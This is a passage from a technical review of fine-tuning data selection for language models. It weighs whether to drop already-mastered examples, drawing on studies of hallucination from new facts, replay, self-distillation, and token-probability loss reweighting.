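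A developer who downloads published scores needs almost no extra compute to use them, so even a scoring method that takes a lot of compute can be worthwhile for that developer. But published scores usually describe the quality or difficulty of the data, so the developer still has to run a new model to find out what it has mastered.

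## When is it a mistake to drop mastered examples?

Dropping mastered examples gives the remaining examples more weight, including those with wrong reference answers and those containing facts the model has never learned. Training on these unfamiliar facts can damage what the model already knows.

### What if the remaining examples contain unknown facts?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" Before fine-tuning, they tested how well Google's PaLM 2-S could answer each one. They put ten different sets of four worked examples before the question, and for each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. That makes 170 answers per question, which they sorted into four categories:

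| Category | Ten most likely answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. The model learned the answers to known questions quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it gave more wrong answers. When half the training questions were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

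Removing the unknown questions made almost no difference to models that stopped early, but it helped a lot after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half of a dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points (8.3 × 0.5), which matches the measured drop.

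Removing only the highly known questions from the natural mixture would raise the share of unknown questions from 36% to 47%. Removing the maybe-known ones as well would raise it to 68%. Using the saved compute for extra epochs would then bring the model closer to the stage where unknown facts do harm.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time:

| Training questions | Accuracy, early stopping | Accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known test questions, 50 epochs |
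|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

These results give some support to dropping mastered examples, since the model learned more from the maybe-known questions than from the highly known ones. But the unknown questions were by far the worst to train on. After 50 epochs on them, the model got only 55.8% of the highly known test questions right. A filter that favors questions the model gets wrong would select these. Dropping the unknown questions as well and keeping the ones in between seems right for factual questions. The direct test of dropping mastered examples, though, would be to remove only the highly known questions from the natural mixture.

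Training can also include unknown questions without teaching the facts. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered did not drop when training continued for 50 epochs.

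### Why do new facts damage old ones?

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a general habit of answering without knowledge. In their experiments, learning unknown facts of some kinds, such as where places are, also made the model worse at other kinds of questions, such as who founded an organization.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and tested this explanation. They taught a model invented facts about entities that had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random codes. The model forgot more real facts as the number of invented ones grew when the names were realistic, but it forgot almost nothing when they were codes, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have made the model lose real facts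 in both cases, so interference between similar names is the better explanation here.

In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. By the end, the model answered 99% of the known training questions correctly, but only 78% of other questions that it had known equally well before. A model trained on the known facts alone scored 96% on those other questions. Training on the known facts therefore kept the model accurate on those facts but did not prevent a large loss elsewhere. Dropping a mastered fact may expose it to the same decline, though keeping it may do little to protect anything outside the dataset.

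Kaplan and colleagues had more success with changes to the training method. In self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a copy, and then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones.

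Self-distillation and attention-only training also reduced forgetting on 15,000 Alpaca examples, few of which are plain factual questions. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The attention-only model was somewhat worse at chat than the standard one, and the self-distilled model was slightly better. A developer can therefore avoid most of this forgetting without deciding which examples to drop.

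With longer responses, dropping whole examples is a blunt tool anyway, because one response can contain both known and unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited the responses instead. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. Break each reference response into separate claims.
2. Have another model write five questions about each factual claim.
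3. Sample two answers to each question from the base model.
4. Count the claim as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
5. Rewrite the response without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

They applied this to 3,468 conversations and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test. When the fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people, evidence from Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on the original responses.

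Much of this improvement came from the model producing less text. It refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4. The paper reports that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false statement does. Either way, the method improves reliability by keeping material the model has mastered and removing material it hasn't, which is the opposite of filtering out mastered material.

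### Do harder examples teach more?

Dropping mastered examples leaves the harder ones, so the case for it is weaker if hard examples are poor training data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compares an example's instruction-following difficulty (IFD) with how much the example helps a model follow related instructions when it is in the prompt.

The paper's abstract reports a negative correlation between difficulty and this benefit, but its results show positive rank correlations of 0.39 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other, so harder examples tended to help slightly more. The harder half and the more helpful half shared 65% of their examples in one dataset and 59% in the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The overlap fell to around chance level only between the hardest tenth and the most helpful tenth. Difficulty is therefore a weak guide to usefulness, and choosing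 the very hardest examples is no safer than choosing others.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, came to a similar conclusion with a broader test. They measured how much each example reduced the model's perplexity on 1,020 varied tasks, using random text of the same length as a control:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{PPL after random text} - \text{PPL after the example}}{\text{PPL with neither}}$$

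The control is needed because a longer prompt tends to lower perplexity even if its content is meaningless. If a task has a perplexity of 5.0 alone, 4.8 after random text and 4.3 after the example, the example's score for that task is 0.10. Yang and colleagues scored a sample of Alpaca this way and trained a classifier to find similar examples in the rest.

The selected 15% were harder than average by IFD, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.025). The selection included some examples of medium difficulty and left out the extreme cases. So neither study shows that models learn more from easy examples than from hard ones overall.

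The comparison methods in *RICO* are more awkward for a filter that drops low-perplexity examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 15% of Alpaca, chosen in different ways:

| Training data | Instruction following | Knowledge | Reasoning | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 17.2 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 38.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 3.3 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 36.8 |
| Random | 12.1 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 40.5 |
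| Lowest perplexity | 19.4 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 41.3 |
| Selected by *RICO* | 25.5 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 43.4 |

Fine-tuning on the examples that the model already predicted best gave better results than using the full dataset, and scored 4.5 points higher than using the least predictable examples. If mastery means that the model assigns a high probability to the reference response, keeping only the mastered examples worked better here than dropping them.

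The low-perplexity examples may have done well mainly because they changed the model less, rather than because they taught it much. The random subset also beat the full dataset by 2.5 points, so more training on Alpaca probably did damage. Low perplexity is also different from low IFD. Models trained on the lowest-IFD examples did worst of all in the early IFD experiments, so whether "easy" data is a good choice depends on how easiness is measured.

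Selection can also leave a model with less practice at following exact instructions. In all four combinations of model and data in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, training on the full dataset scored 0.9 to 6.5 points higher on IFEval than training on the best selected 10%. In *RICO*, training on the selected 15% improved Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 15.7 to 21.2, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 32.3 to 23.1 and Llama 2 7B's from 15.5 to 8.1.

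The full runs had many more updates than the selected ones, so coverage may not be the only reason. Still, an instruction on an easy subject can help the model learn to follow a format. A filter that judges mastery by the content of the answer could remove many such instructions before the model follows formats reliably.

### Does familiar material protect old skills?

Developers sometimes mix general data into fine-tuning to prevent forgetting, a practice called replay. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can also improve performance on the new task, although developers usually expect it to slightly reduce that performance.

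Researchers pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. The total was always 4 billion tokens, so replaying more web text during fine-tuning meant less pretraining beforehand. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned the learning rate and number of repetitions for standard fine-tuning.

The best amount of replay lowered validation loss on the new material in all three domains. To reach the same loss, standard fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data and 1.09 times as much code. Replay also reduced forgetting of the original web text. It made much less difference when the models had already trained on some of the new material during pretraining.

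Kotha and Liang's small models could be trained on the new data up to 64 times before validation loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues saw it rise after about two epochs with 8-billion-parameter models. Kotha and Liang's models had been trained on only about 4 billion tokens before fine-tuning and had much more to learn from each pass, so their limit of 64 passes is not a useful guide for fine-tuning a modern assistant.

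Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. Loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay makes the change of data less abrupt. Replay may also stop the model from fitting noise in a small dataset. They illustrate this second reason with a 400-coefficient linear regression. With too few fine-tuning points, the regression fits their noise, and adding some pretraining points reduces the error. Penalizing large coefficients worked better than replay in this toy problem. But weight decay, the nearest equivalent for language models, had little effect in the real experiments.

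Replay also helped larger models. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites and mixed in general instruction data. Accuracy started at 32.9% and rose by up to 4.5%, more than it did when they mixed in demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. Replaying general text while training Llama 3.1 8B on Basque improved its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

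This is good evidence for keeping familiar kinds of data, but weaker evidence for keeping mastered examples. Kotha and Liang drew fresh text instead of repeating old text, and they did not select it for low loss. The web-navigation experiment comes closest to testing mastered examples, because an instruction-tuned model can probably already handle many general instructions. Replay also takes compute, because a run in which half of the examples are replayed needs twice as many steps to cover the same new data.

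Another option is to keep mastered instructions but change their reference answers. Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning* with a method called S3FT. The model trains on its own answer if a judge finds it correct, and otherwise on the reference or a paraphrase of it. They report that S3FT roughly halved the drop in performance on general benchmarks compared with standard SFT, and that the model also did better on the new tasks.

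The model's own answer already has a fairly high probability, so training on it does not force the model to adopt someone else's wording. This alone could explain the benefit, even if the mastered instructions contribute nothing. Testing that would require a run that drops those instructions entirely. Shen and colleagues found that replaying earlier correct answers reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning, so it is plausible that the mastered instructions do help.

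Checking a model's own answers before training on them matters, at least for factual instructions. Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, an earlier method that trains a model on its own answers to factual prompts without checking them. In the biography test, evidence supported 34.0% of the claims after this training, compared with 36.0% after training on the original reference answers. A model's own answers are close to what it already tends to produce, but some are wrong, and training on them can reinforce those errors.

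### Should training favor likely tokens?

The same question comes up for single tokens. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by p, the model's probability for that token. In their experiments on mathematics, models improved more with this loss than with standard SFT. This result seems to contradict Ruan and colleagues' experiments, in which reweighting by 1 − p reduced over-memorization.

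Treating each weight as a constant, the gradient on the reference token's logit is 1 − p with standard SFT, p(1 − p) with dynamic fine-tuning and (1 − p)² with the other reweighting:

| Probability of the reference token | Standard SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning | Reweighting by 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
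| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Compared with standard SFT, dynamic fine-tuning leaves the gradients of mastered tokens almost unchanged and removes most of the gradient from very unlikely tokens. The largest gradients then come from tokens with a probability near 0.5. Similarly, in GRPO, the model learns most from prompts it solves about half the time.

Dynamic fine-tuning gives mastered tokens more influence relative to unlikely ones. With standard SFT, a token with probability 0.01 has 99 times the gradient of a token with probability 0.99, while with dynamic fine-tuning their gradients are equal. This relative influence can matter more than the absolute values in the table because Adam largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradients.

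Ignoring unlikely tokens protects the model when those tokens are arbitrary choices of wording or mistakes in the references. *ProFit*'s results fit this case, since training only on likely tokens beat training on all of them. But when unlikely tokens carry something new, ignoring them prevents the model from learning it. A model that starts with a probability of 0.01 for the correct token gets only a hundredth of the usual gradient.

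*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several probability-based losses and found that the best choice depended on the model's starting ability. In mathematics, where the models were already strong, losses that favor likely tokens did better than the standard loss. On unfamiliar puzzles, where the models were weak, the standard loss did better. On medical questions, which fell in between, neither had a clear advantage.

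Ruan and colleagues' reweighting suits a different situation. They trained for ten epochs on short mathematical solutions. By then the model had probably learned most tokens well, and the main danger was overconfidence. Early in a run on mixed data, unlikely tokens may be the greater danger. It might make sense to use both methods at different stages, though none of these experiments tests that.

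Among filters that drop whole examples, RHO-LOSS can skip unpredictable responses as well as mastered ones, while TailSFT keeps training on incorrect reference answers and on facts the model cannot learn easily. TailSFT therefore depends more on clean data and on stopping before the model memorizes the remaining examples.
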